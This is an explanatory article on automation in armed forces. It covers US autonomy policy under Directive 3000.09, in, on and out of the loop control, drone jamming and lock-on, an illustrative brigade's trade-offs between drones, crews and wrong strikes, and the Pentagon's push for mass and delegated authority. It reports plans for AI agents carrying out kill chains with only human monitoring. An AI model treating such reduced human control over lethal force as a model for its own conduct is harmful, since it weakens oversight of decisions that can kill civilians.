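# Automation in armed forces: force design, risk tolerance and human control

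## What force design, risk tolerance and human control mean

Automation in armed forces means giving machines tasks that soldiers, sailors and aircrew used to do, such as keeping watch, steering, carrying supplies, sorting intelligence and, in some cases, finding a target and firing at it. Naval mines were sinking ships without anyone setting them off in the nineteenth century, and homing torpedoes date from the Second World War. Cheap drones, and software that recognises objects in images, have since spread automation from a few specialised weapons to almost every branch of an army. A force that automates has to decide what it will build (force design), how much risk it will accept (risk tolerance) and at what point a person decides on the use of force (human control).

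Force design is the set of decisions about what kinds of units, weapons and people an armed force will have, and in what proportions. For example, on 1 October 2026 the US Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery and engineering, more careers in robotics and a single official with authority over buying autonomous equipment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such an order determines who will be trained and what equipment will be available when the army has to fight.

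A day earlier Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the US military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial capability. She also writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this rank by statute. According to the National Law Review, however, the president can create the command under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days. This second reading is probably safer, because it cites a specific statute and the precedent of Space Command in 2019. If it is right, Congress can still influence the plan through its power to confirm the commander and to grant the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants.

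Risk tolerance is how much chance of a given loss an institution accepts in return for an expected gain. A captain who switches a ship's defensive gun to automatic during a missile attack accepts a small chance of hitting a friendly aircraft in return for a much larger chance of saving the ship. The main US policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows for trade-offs like this. Its current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The definition expressly excludes "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

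Human control is the ability of people to decide, limit, supervise and stop the use of force by a system. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. In the field, however, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in Noah Tan's Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The degree of human control over an Altius therefore depends on the user's rules as well as on the engineering.

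### Five kinds of risk

Much of the argument about automation comes from people using "risk" to mean different things. An admiral thinking of the crew who stay ashore can be right that a drone boat lowers risk, and a lawyer thinking of the fishing boats nearby can also be right that it raises risk.

Risk to force is the chance of losing one's own people and equipment. Commanders normally accept this risk within the limits of their orders. Uncrewed systems reduce the risk to people almost by definition. Equipment losses also matter less if the systems are attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

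Risk to mission is the chance that an operation fails to achieve its aim. The same commander usually accepts it, and often trades it against risk to force. For example, sending a remotely piloted drone to bomb a bridge spares an aircrew, but the attack may fail if the enemy jams the radio link. More senior officials handle the risk in a whole war plan. In the United States, the most senior officer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assesses the risk in carrying out the national military strategy. According to the U.S. Army War College's *The Chairman's Risk Assessment (CRA)*, the Secretary of Defense then forwards the assessment to Congress with comments and, if necessary, a plan for reducing the risk.

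The distinction between "risk to mission" and "risk to force" is useful for choosing between a crewed and an uncrewed weapon, because it separates losing the battle from losing the crew. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making* dismisses both as legacy terms or fallacies that serve no purpose in strategic competition, the long rivalry between great powers short of war. That criticism has some merit, since such a rivalry may have no single mission to fail at.

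The commander also decides how much risk to civilians to accept, within limits set by the law of war and by the rules of engagement that governments and higher headquarters issue. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, US reviewers must verify that the design and the plan for its use account for risks to "non-targets". Civilians have no say in accepting this risk, so critics watch for risk transfer, which means lowering the danger to one's own forces in a way that raises it for others. Replacing a patrol with an armed drone protects the patrol, but whether it raises the danger to a village depends on what the drone's sensors can tell apart.

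The risk of unwanted escalation is the chance that a use of force starts or widens a war that the government did not want. Ministers and heads of government should decide whether to take that risk. Automation can unintentionally shift the decision to lower ranks, since an armed patrol drone that fires on a foreign warship in peacetime may create a crisis before any minister has heard of it.

Another risk is fielding a system at the wrong time. Troops may discover its faults in combat if it arrives too early, or die for lack of it if it arrives too late. Officials who approve weapons accept the risk of fielding them too early, and legislatures share that risk through the funding they approve and the questions they ask. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress, asked ten officials such questions about ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines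 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, are too few to give a rate for the whole department, but it is still a poor result that three of the ten officials did not know something so basic about monitoring.

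People have tended not to be held responsible for the risk of delay, because a casualty is rarely traced to a refusal to approve a weapon. Hegseth tried to change this for counter-drone defences in a memo of 28 September 2026. Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester goes to the secretary's office. The official release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise any compromise of public or service members' safety. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)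 Officials may find it hard to follow both instructions, since they must now explain refusals in writing.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. A person in the loop must approve an engagement before the weapon fires. A person on the loop watches the system and can stop it. People out of the loop can do neither once the system is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories of Directive 3000.09: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have humans out of the loop.

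The vocabulary is useful but misleading because it describes only the last moments before a weapon fires. People make decisions long before that. Engineers choose the sensors, which determine what the weapon can tell apart. Testers decide which conditions to try. Staff officers load the types of target, and a commander assigns an area and a time. Four weapons and tools show how much the vocabulary leaves out.

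An ordinary naval mine, once armed, explodes when a hull touches it or when its sensors detect a ship's magnetic field or noise. Nobody approves the explosion or can stop it, so people are completely out of the loop at that point. They control the mine only through earlier choices: the trigger setting, where and when to lay it and, if it has a timer, the date on which it deactivates. Those choices may still give them considerable control over a mine laid across the mouth of an enemy naval base. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines.

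A ship's automatic close-in gun is a radar-directed cannon that shoots down missiles at the end of their flight. In automatic mode, it tracks and fires without further orders while a human "on the loop" watches, ready to switch it off. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds. The operator may have time to stop the gun, but hardly enough to work out whether to do so. Most of the judgment therefore goes into the earlier decision to turn the gun on, given the ship's location and the other ships and aircraft nearby.

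A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. One example, the Israeli Harpy, has existed since the early 1990s. In its autonomous mode it stays up for as long as nine hours, compares radio emissions with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match, according to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2022). People compile the library and choose the region and time, but no one approves the dive. The limits on area and time matter a lot because a radar emits the same signal in open desert as beside a hospital, and someone could move it from one to the other within nine hours.

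A target-recommendation program is decision-support software that sorts intelligence and ranks possible targets for an officer, who approves or rejects each one. It does not release weapons. By the loop vocabulary this is the most controlled of the four cases, but the software has already narrowed thousands of places to the few the officer will look at. Directive 3000.09 does not cover the program because it does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. US targeting doctrine does address such tools. An unpublished revision approved in April 2026 foresees a change from a human who "initiates actions" to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for what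 they strike.

The recommendation program ranks highest of the four and the mine lowest if the only criterion is the human's place in the loop. The order is much less certain if the criterion is how much human thought went into what gets hit, because a staff may argue for weeks over a minefield, while an officer may approve a recommended target in a minute.

### The wording of Directive 3000.09, and its rival

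The United States adopted the directive in 2012, before any other country had a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, and reissued it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is intended to "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence. As Allen points out in the CSIS commentary, the Harpy counts as autonomous even though it runs on ordinary software. A missile that steers itself with the most advanced software available is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

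The semi-autonomous category is broad. It includes weapons that can find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which to engage. It also includes homing missiles that lock on only after launch. The operator of such a missile uses tactics to "maximize the probability" that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on, so a target counted as "selected by an operator" may be only very probably the one the operator chose.

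A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank. Tan's article in Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and a drone that cannot tell those tanks from others of the same model would in effect be attacking a type.

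The directive requires all these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials deliberately left "appropriate" open. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Judgment covers the decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. It therefore fits the mine and the Harpy better than the idea of a human in the loop does.

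Limits on area and time come under the same heading. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further human input. The 2023 edition added geographic area and other operational constraints to this requirement. It also dropped a sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing their communications link. It replaced that sentence with a broader condition, under which a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous from the senior review of autonomous weapons only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously.

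The directive contains no general rule that a person must approve each strike. Even some senior officers have misunderstood this. In 2021 the colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required him to have a human authorise the engagement, and the four-star general at the head of Army Futures Command said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen replied that neither this directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. In June 2026, the month the White House ordered an update of the directive, a Pentagon official still told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well describe current practice, though a practice is easier to change than a rule. Tan found no report that the United States fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no official statement ruling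 it out.

Many states and campaigners favour a rival standard, meaningful human control, under which people must understand a weapon's effects and be able to limit them. This standard also doesn't require a person to approve every shot. But "meaningful" control implies a minimum that holds for every weapon, whereas officials can decide that very little human judgment is "appropriate". Governments have not agreed on what that minimum is. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons.

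The current debate includes four views on how to settle force design, risk tolerance and human control. Advocates of mass and speed want large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems with authority to fire delegated in advance, because they expect that a side that waits for a person to decide will lose. Others want engineers to treat human judgment as a design requirement from the start. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) takes this view, drawing on Ramos's time with a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Campaigners and a growing number of states want international law to ban or regulate autonomous weapons, rather than leave the limits to each armed force's own policy. More cautious force planners doubt that uncrewed systems can replace crewed ships, aircraft and brigades, and would add them while keeping the crewed forces.

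## How a choice about one limits the other two

Planners who choose equipment, commanders who decide how much risk to accept, and ministers who set the degree of human control need to consult one another, because each choice limits the other two. An army that buys drones by the hundred thousand will struggle to have a person approve every strike. A parliament that insists on such approval also roughly determines how many radios and drone crews the army must pay for.

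### From cheap drones to orders given in advance

A force that loses a crewed aircraft may also have to rescue its crew. After the US Air Force lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to recover its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A drone has no crew to rescue, and if it is also cheap, a commander can send it on attacks that would be reckless with a crew aboard, and send another when it fails. A force that tolerates such losses will want many drones. Ukraine built nearly 2 million in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Its leaders hope drones can make up for a shortage of soldiers and for Russia's advantage in artillery, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw.

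Drone operators can still be at risk. The Australian Army Research Centre describes drones as delivering lethal effects "at no risk to the operator", which is true of a pilot on another continent but hardly of a Ukrainian team near the front. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", according to The Cipher Brief.

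An armed force with large numbers of drones soon runs short of people to fly them. The usual small attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera. Someone else watches the sensors, another person prepares the explosive and a commander decides on the attack. CSIS counts three to six people for one strike. Ukrainian frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength, according to The Cipher Brief, and some have 30%.

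Training also takes time. An operator of traditional remotely piloted weapons needs three to four weeks of it, according to Richard Drake's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He adds that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update can mean more training. Drake proposes having one operator supervise several drones, setting their tasks and limits and authorising engagements while software flies them.

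Jamming worsens the shortage by wasting the crews' work. A radio-controlled drone sends back video and receives steering commands, and a jammer blocks those signals by broadcasting on the same frequencies at higher power. Portable Russian jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200–300 metres, according to CSIS, and larger ones cover wide areas. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones, and hills and buildings block the signal.

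Terminal autonomy gets round the small jammers. The pilot finds the target and locks on while the drone is still out of the jammer's reach, and the software then steers the drone to the chosen point even if the link is lost. CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the figures rest on interviews rather than controlled trials. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the pilot gives up control only for the last moments. But a family could walk out of the house next door in that time. A person has still chosen the target, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

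If wide-area jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, the drone has nothing to lock on to. The commander must then either accept that the drone will return without striking or let it search for a target by itself. If it searches by itself, a human must decide before launch, by delegating authority to it within stated limits. The same is true without jamming when too many drones are in the air for people to watch every camera.

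A commander can include a lot in such an order. A July 2025 article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, proposes giving drones a version of "commander's intent", the army's practice of telling subordinates the desired result and key tasks so that they can carry on when they lose contact. People already make many targeting decisions early. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that in NATO's targeting cycle, political guidance determines which sets of targets the staff may consider, and the staff then locate particular targets and gather information about them.

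Some lawyers and officers conclude that human judgment belongs at this earlier stage. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the law of war requires people to judge in which circumstances to use a weapon, but doesn't require the weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, wants Pentagon policy to define judgment across the whole engagement process instead of focusing so heavily on what an operator can do after activation. The earlier decisions do count, but someone who approves a strike in advance has to rely on a forecast of what will be there rather than a current picture. The forecast gets less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the busier the area is. Forecasting may also get harder if, as Sari (2026) expects, machine learning spreads autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

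### From limits on risk back to the force

A choice about human control also limits force design and risk tolerance. Suppose a government requires a person to approve each strike, which US policy does not, as Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The force then needs a link that still works when approval is due, using jam-resistant radios, relay drones or cables. It also needs a picture good enough to judge by and a person free to look at it. These requirements raise the price of each drone or the number of people needed to operate it, so a fixed budget buys fewer drones. Commanders will be less willing to lose them, and the force moves back towards the small number of expensive machines that cheap drones were meant to supplement.

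Drake writes that older drone types can need as many as 150–200 people each, counting maintenance crews, pilots and targeting staff. With that many people, a force can closely supervise every shot from a large remotely piloted aircraft, but it cannot treat the aircraft as attritable.

A low tolerance for civilian harm affects which sensors a force needs and which targets it permits. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian add-on kit ZIR recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away. A commander who permits attacks only on tanks and artillery needs the software to recognise large, distinctive objects. If trucks are also permitted, the software has to tell an army truck from a farmer's, and a small camera may not show the difference. A thermal camera helps because it can show whether a vehicle has been running recently, but it adds to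 the cost. If trucks are left off the list, something else has to hit them, perhaps artillery or drones under direct human control.

Careful review can also delay weapons and their updates. Under the Department of Defense's directive, an autonomous weapon subject to senior review needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. It must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. This is a sensible precaution against hitting the wrong target, but it is hard to fit into a war in which drones need updating every six to twelve weeks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests it.

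### An illustrative brigade

The trade-offs are easier to see in an imaginary brigade that must hit 100 targets a day, using four-person teams that each fly ten sorties a day. The numbers are illustrative, though the hit rates and team size fall within the ranges that CSIS gives for Ukraine. The number of drones the brigade needs each day is 100 divided by the hit rate. Dividing that by ten gives the number of teams, and multiplying the number of teams by four gives the number of people.

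The brigade needs about 667 drones and 267 people if it uses hand-flown drones that hit 15% of the time, but about 133 drones and 53 people (56 if it can form only whole teams) if it uses lock-on drones that hit 75% of the time. If 1% of the lock-on drones strike the wrong object, the brigade makes about 1.3 errors a day, or 40 a month. With ten times as many launches, it makes about 13 a day.

The table changes one input at a time. For comparison, it applies the same 1% error rate to the hand-flown drones.

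| Case | Drones a day | People in teams | Wrong strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown, 15% hit rate | 667 | 267 | 6.7 |
| Lock-on, 75% hit rate | 133 | 53 | 1.3 |
| Lock-on, hit rate falls to 50% | 200 | 80 | 2 |
| Lock-on, teams of six | 133 | 80 | 1.3 |
| Lock-on, error rate falls to 0.1% | 133 | 53 | 0.13 |
| Lock-on, ten times the launches | 1,333 | 533 | 13 |
| Lock-on, live approval required, half the links fail | 267 | 107 | 1.3 |

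On these assumptions, the lock-on drones are safer for bystanders than the hand-flown ones because the brigade launches a fifth as many to hit the same 100 targets. That advantage disappears if the brigade keeps all 267 people and has them fly lock-on drones to hit 500 targets a day, because it will then make 6.7 errors, as many as with the hand-flown drones. Commanders under pressure will probably want to hit the extra targets.

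If the brigade can spare only 100 people, they form 25 teams and fly 250 sorties, so at least 40% of the drones must hit. Hand-flown drones with a 15% hit rate fall short, but CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30–50%. Better training can therefore be an alternative to automation in this case. But if each team needs six people instead of four, the same 100 can form only 16 teams, and the required hit rate rises to 62.5%, which is more than even highly skilled pilots typically reach.

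A limit of one wrong strike a day would narrowly rule out the lock-on force as it stands, because 133 launches a day allow an error rate of only 0.75%. With ten times the launches, the error rate would have to be below 0.075%. The same limit on civilian harm may therefore permit an autonomous drone in a small force but forbid it in a large one. Reviews under Directive 3000.09 assess weapons by type, and the approval criteria do not mention how many a force will launch.

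The time available for each approval also depends on scale. If one approval covers every drone sent at a target, a single supervisor working a ten-hour day has six minutes for each of 100 targets. At 1,000 targets, the supervisor has 36 seconds for each, which may be too little for a real check. With a five-minute minimum per approval, the larger force could still operate, but it would need nine supervisors instead of one, only a small addition to its crew of 533. This assumes that the targets appear at an even pace. If half of them appear during an hour's attack, the nine supervisors have about 65 seconds for each.

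Requiring a live link adds more to the number of drones and people the brigade needs than requiring supervisors does. The last row of the table assumes a stricter rule, under which a person must be able to see the target and approve the strike until the moment of impact. If jamming cuts half the links and those drones abort, the brigade needs twice as many drones and crews. If it cuts nine links in ten, the brigade needs 1,333 drones and 533 people, twice as many as with the hand-flown drones. A commander who has to hit 100 targets in heavy jamming can't accept this rule without much better links.

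Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports an estimate from Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000–3,000. A piloted night drone with lock-on costs about $700. At roughly three to four times the price, the self-searching drone would have to hit three to four times as often to match the lock-on drone's cost per hit, counting only the drones, which is impossible if the lock-on drone already hits 75% of the time. It becomes the better buy if it keeps a 75% hit rate in jamming that cuts the lock-on drone's rate below about 18–26%, or if it saves enough crews. Sine Engineering and another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, each recommend what they sell. Sine Engineering says that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in hard missions. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth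 Law prefers adding lock-on to cheap drones, which he says makes them two to four times more effective.

### Ways to break the links

None of these links is inevitable, because a force can often automate something other than the choice of target, or protect the connection to the person who makes that choice.

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it to carry video and commands, so radio jammers cannot break the link. The pilot can watch and abort until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot, so fibre prevents jamming but does not ease the shortage of people. US policy is lenient toward such weapons, since its directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually by wire.

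Automating the journey deals with the shortage of personnel. Ukrainian heavy bomber drones often fly 35–60 kilometres to a target, which takes over 25 minutes each way, so a pilot who steers one throughout spends most of the time in transit. Euromaidan Press reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, plans the routes in software so that one pilot can handle as many as five bombers, taking over each for only a few minutes to aim its bombs. The unit needs fewer pilots, and people still make the decision to strike. But the pilot needs a working link for those few minutes near the target, where jamming is likely to be worst.

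Partial automation helps there as well. According to CSIS, the widely used Ukrainian targeting system VGI-9 has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone. The pilot looks for a target after the link returns on the other side. Ground robots from the Ukrainian firm DevDroid also drive themselves across short stretches without a link, and then the operator takes over again. These methods work when the jamming has gaps.

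Another option is to delegate the decision to fire only in defence. The directive doesn't require senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An incoming missile is easier to tell from its surroundings than a truck on a road, and the operator has very little time to respond, so delegation is more useful and less risky in defence than in attack. But defensive guns and interceptors can't attack the brigade's 100 targets, so this option doesn't reduce the pressure for autonomy in attack.

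Limiting where and when a weapon may fire makes the forecast behind an advance order more reliable. It is much easier to predict what will happen over an hour in an area that civilians have left than over a day in a town. The limits must also hold when the weapon's sensors and links start to fail. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that a weapon should lose permission to fire as soon as, for example, its position or its view of the target becomes uncertain, and regain it only slowly, after steady evidence or new human input. Otherwise an enemy could switch a jammer on and off, and a single clean reading would restore permission to fire.

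Oktenli anticipates the objection that an enemy will then jam continuously and create a safe haven. He answers that the weapon can keep its other permissions, such as navigating, tracking and relaying data, and that it could still engage some kinds of targets if several independent onboard sensors agree. This answer is reasonable but doesn't eliminate the problem, because such a drone costs more, and a commander who can't afford it has to accept that some missions will fail.

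Logistics and reconnaissance offer the easiest gains. Chulyk says that 70–80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. With his firm's modules, a small drone flies to an observation point, watches for 30–40 minutes and returns. The pilot only turns the camera, so one person can run several drones. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) called logistics and sustainment a relatively safe and underrated use of AI. Unarmed platforms fall outside Directive 3000.09. An army can therefore save a lot of labour before it delegates any decision to fire. But more reconnaissance also finds more targets, which somebody has to approve.

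Automation doesn't always reduce the number of people a force needs. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, warned in the Euromaidan Press article that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means that an earlier choice makes it very hard to change course later. Suppose the illustrative brigade replaces its lock-on drones with ones that search for targets on their own and have no video link. It keeps 53 people to prepare and launch them. A year later, after a drone hits a bus, the government once again wants a person to approve each strike. If the 53 go back to old hand-flown drones, they can hit about 20 targets a day instead of 100. Hitting 100 would take more than 200 extra people, each with several weeks of training, and the instructors may have left. Going back to lock-on drones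 would be easier, but they need radios and work poorly in the kind of jamming that made the brigade give up its radios.

By then the training system will also have changed. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. This is a great advantage in a war, but it also means that a force can stop producing skilled pilots and hardly notice, because the drones keep hitting their targets.

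A choice of equipment can limit a force for a decade. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with a view to use in Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it in Ukraine in 2022. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times to gather what they needed for a successor, the X10D, which can resist jamming. An army that leaves out the video link today because it expects not to need one could face a similar redesign.

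An army can also become dependent on a supplier's software. Many manufacturers supply their own control software, such as Anduril's Lattice, which CSIS says is a solution only for the company's own drones. If one supplier owns the software an officer uses to approve strikes, the army may need that supplier's cooperation to change the approval rule. Drake recommends open designs and common control standards partly for this reason. CSIS also says it is far easier to build a system around new equipment and attach older equipment later than to do the reverse. Ukraine took the first approach with Delta, its battlefield-management software. Human approval is probably also easier to include in the first version than to add later, so it makes sense to include it even if commanders expect to switch it off for some missions.

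Lock-in is weaker for cheap drones than for ships, which may serve for thirty years. A force that uses up its drones within months can change the design with the next order. Crews, instructors, radio networks and habits of command take longer to rebuild. They also affect the choice about human control, because an army with thousands of trained pilots and a costly protected network has good reason to keep a person in the loop even where a defensive weapon would work better without one.

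The rules on autonomous weapons can change faster than the forces that use them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. A new edition could restore or remove a requirement within months, but it could not bring back crews and radios the services had already given up. The current criteria for senior review cover the weapon's design, testing, training and legality, but not whether the force could still go back to approving each strike.

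## The case for mass, speed and delegated authority

Advocates of mass and speed want armed forces to buy cheap uncrewed systems in very large numbers, field them quickly and authorise them in advance to act when nobody can supervise them. The Pentagon's current leaders argue openly for numbers and speed, and more cautiously for delegated authority. Owen West and Max Strasiser, whom Hegseth chose to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote to companies in October 2026 that American power had rested since the Cold War on "a small number of sophisticated, expensive weapons". They added that this model "has been disrupted", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

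### The argument

A small fleet cannot easily absorb losses. If a navy has ten destroyers in a region and two are sunk, it loses a fifth of its strength there and may wait years for replacements. A navy that spreads the same money over hundreds of drone boats can lose dozens and keep operating, and the enemy has to find and hit each boat separately.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave the argument from numbers a mathematical form during the First World War. In his model, every unit can aim at any enemy unit. A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Ten units must each be nine times as effective as the enemy's to match thirty. By the same rule, an aircraft that costs as much as 20 drones would have to be 400 times as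 effective as one drone to be worth the money. However, the model overstates the drones' advantage because it assumes that they all have the range to reach the battle and can find targets there. If they arrive a few at a time, or fire blindly into an area, the aircraft needs to be only about 20 times as effective.

Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" that keeps costly weapons alongside massed drones, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He compares the costly weapons to lightning and the drones to the wind and rain of a thunderstorm.

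Advocates also want the first losses to be machines rather than soldiers. Engineers clearing a path through a minefield must work in a place that the defender has chosen and can probably hit. The US Army's order of 1 October calls for autonomous breaching systems and resupply boats by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. This part of the case is hard to dispute, partly because a mine-clearing machine does not need authority to fire on people.

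Delay in equipping a force is also a risk. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems* reports that in November 2025 Hegseth told an audience of officers and executives that the Pentagon would have failed "if our warfighters die or our country loses because we took too long" to equip them. Speed here means continuing to change a weapon as well as delivering it early. Hegseth said in September 2026 that the lesson of Ukraine is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a force needs a system built to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. If drones in Ukraine need an update every six to twelve weeks, a force that takes three years to approve a drone will field it 13 to 26 updates late.

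The argument for delegated authority rests on the shortage of drone crews, on jamming and on attacks that leave only seconds to respond. American officials seldom make this argument bluntly, but it appears in the joint targeting doctrine of April 2026. According to a passage quoted in a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

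The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for mass. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But Ukrainian pilots steer most of these drones and choose the targets, so the figure is weak evidence about machines that choose their own. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that US operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth" of munitions stocks. A force that runs short of costly missiles has good reason to want cheaper ones, whether people or machines aim them.

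### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The policy began before the present administration. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the end of that period the Pentagon had received hundreds. The shortfall could plausibly have come from the department's buying procedures, which advocates of speed tend to blame in such cases, but also from factories that could not build fast enough or software that was not ready.

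On 10 July 2025 Hegseth issued a memorandum on drones. He later described it, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, as a commitment to strengthen American drone manufacturing, arm combat units with low-cost systems and train the force to use them. The memorandum treats small drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of durable property. A soldier who loses durable property may have to explain the loss to an investigator, so units tend to fly their drones cautiously in training and leave them in storage. Firing a rifle cartridge does not lead to an investigation. The change therefore raises tolerance for losing equipment without changing the rules on who may fire at what.

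The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 went further. It directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects (Department of War, 2026). In one, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and contracts that permit "any lawful use", which conflicted with the limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep.

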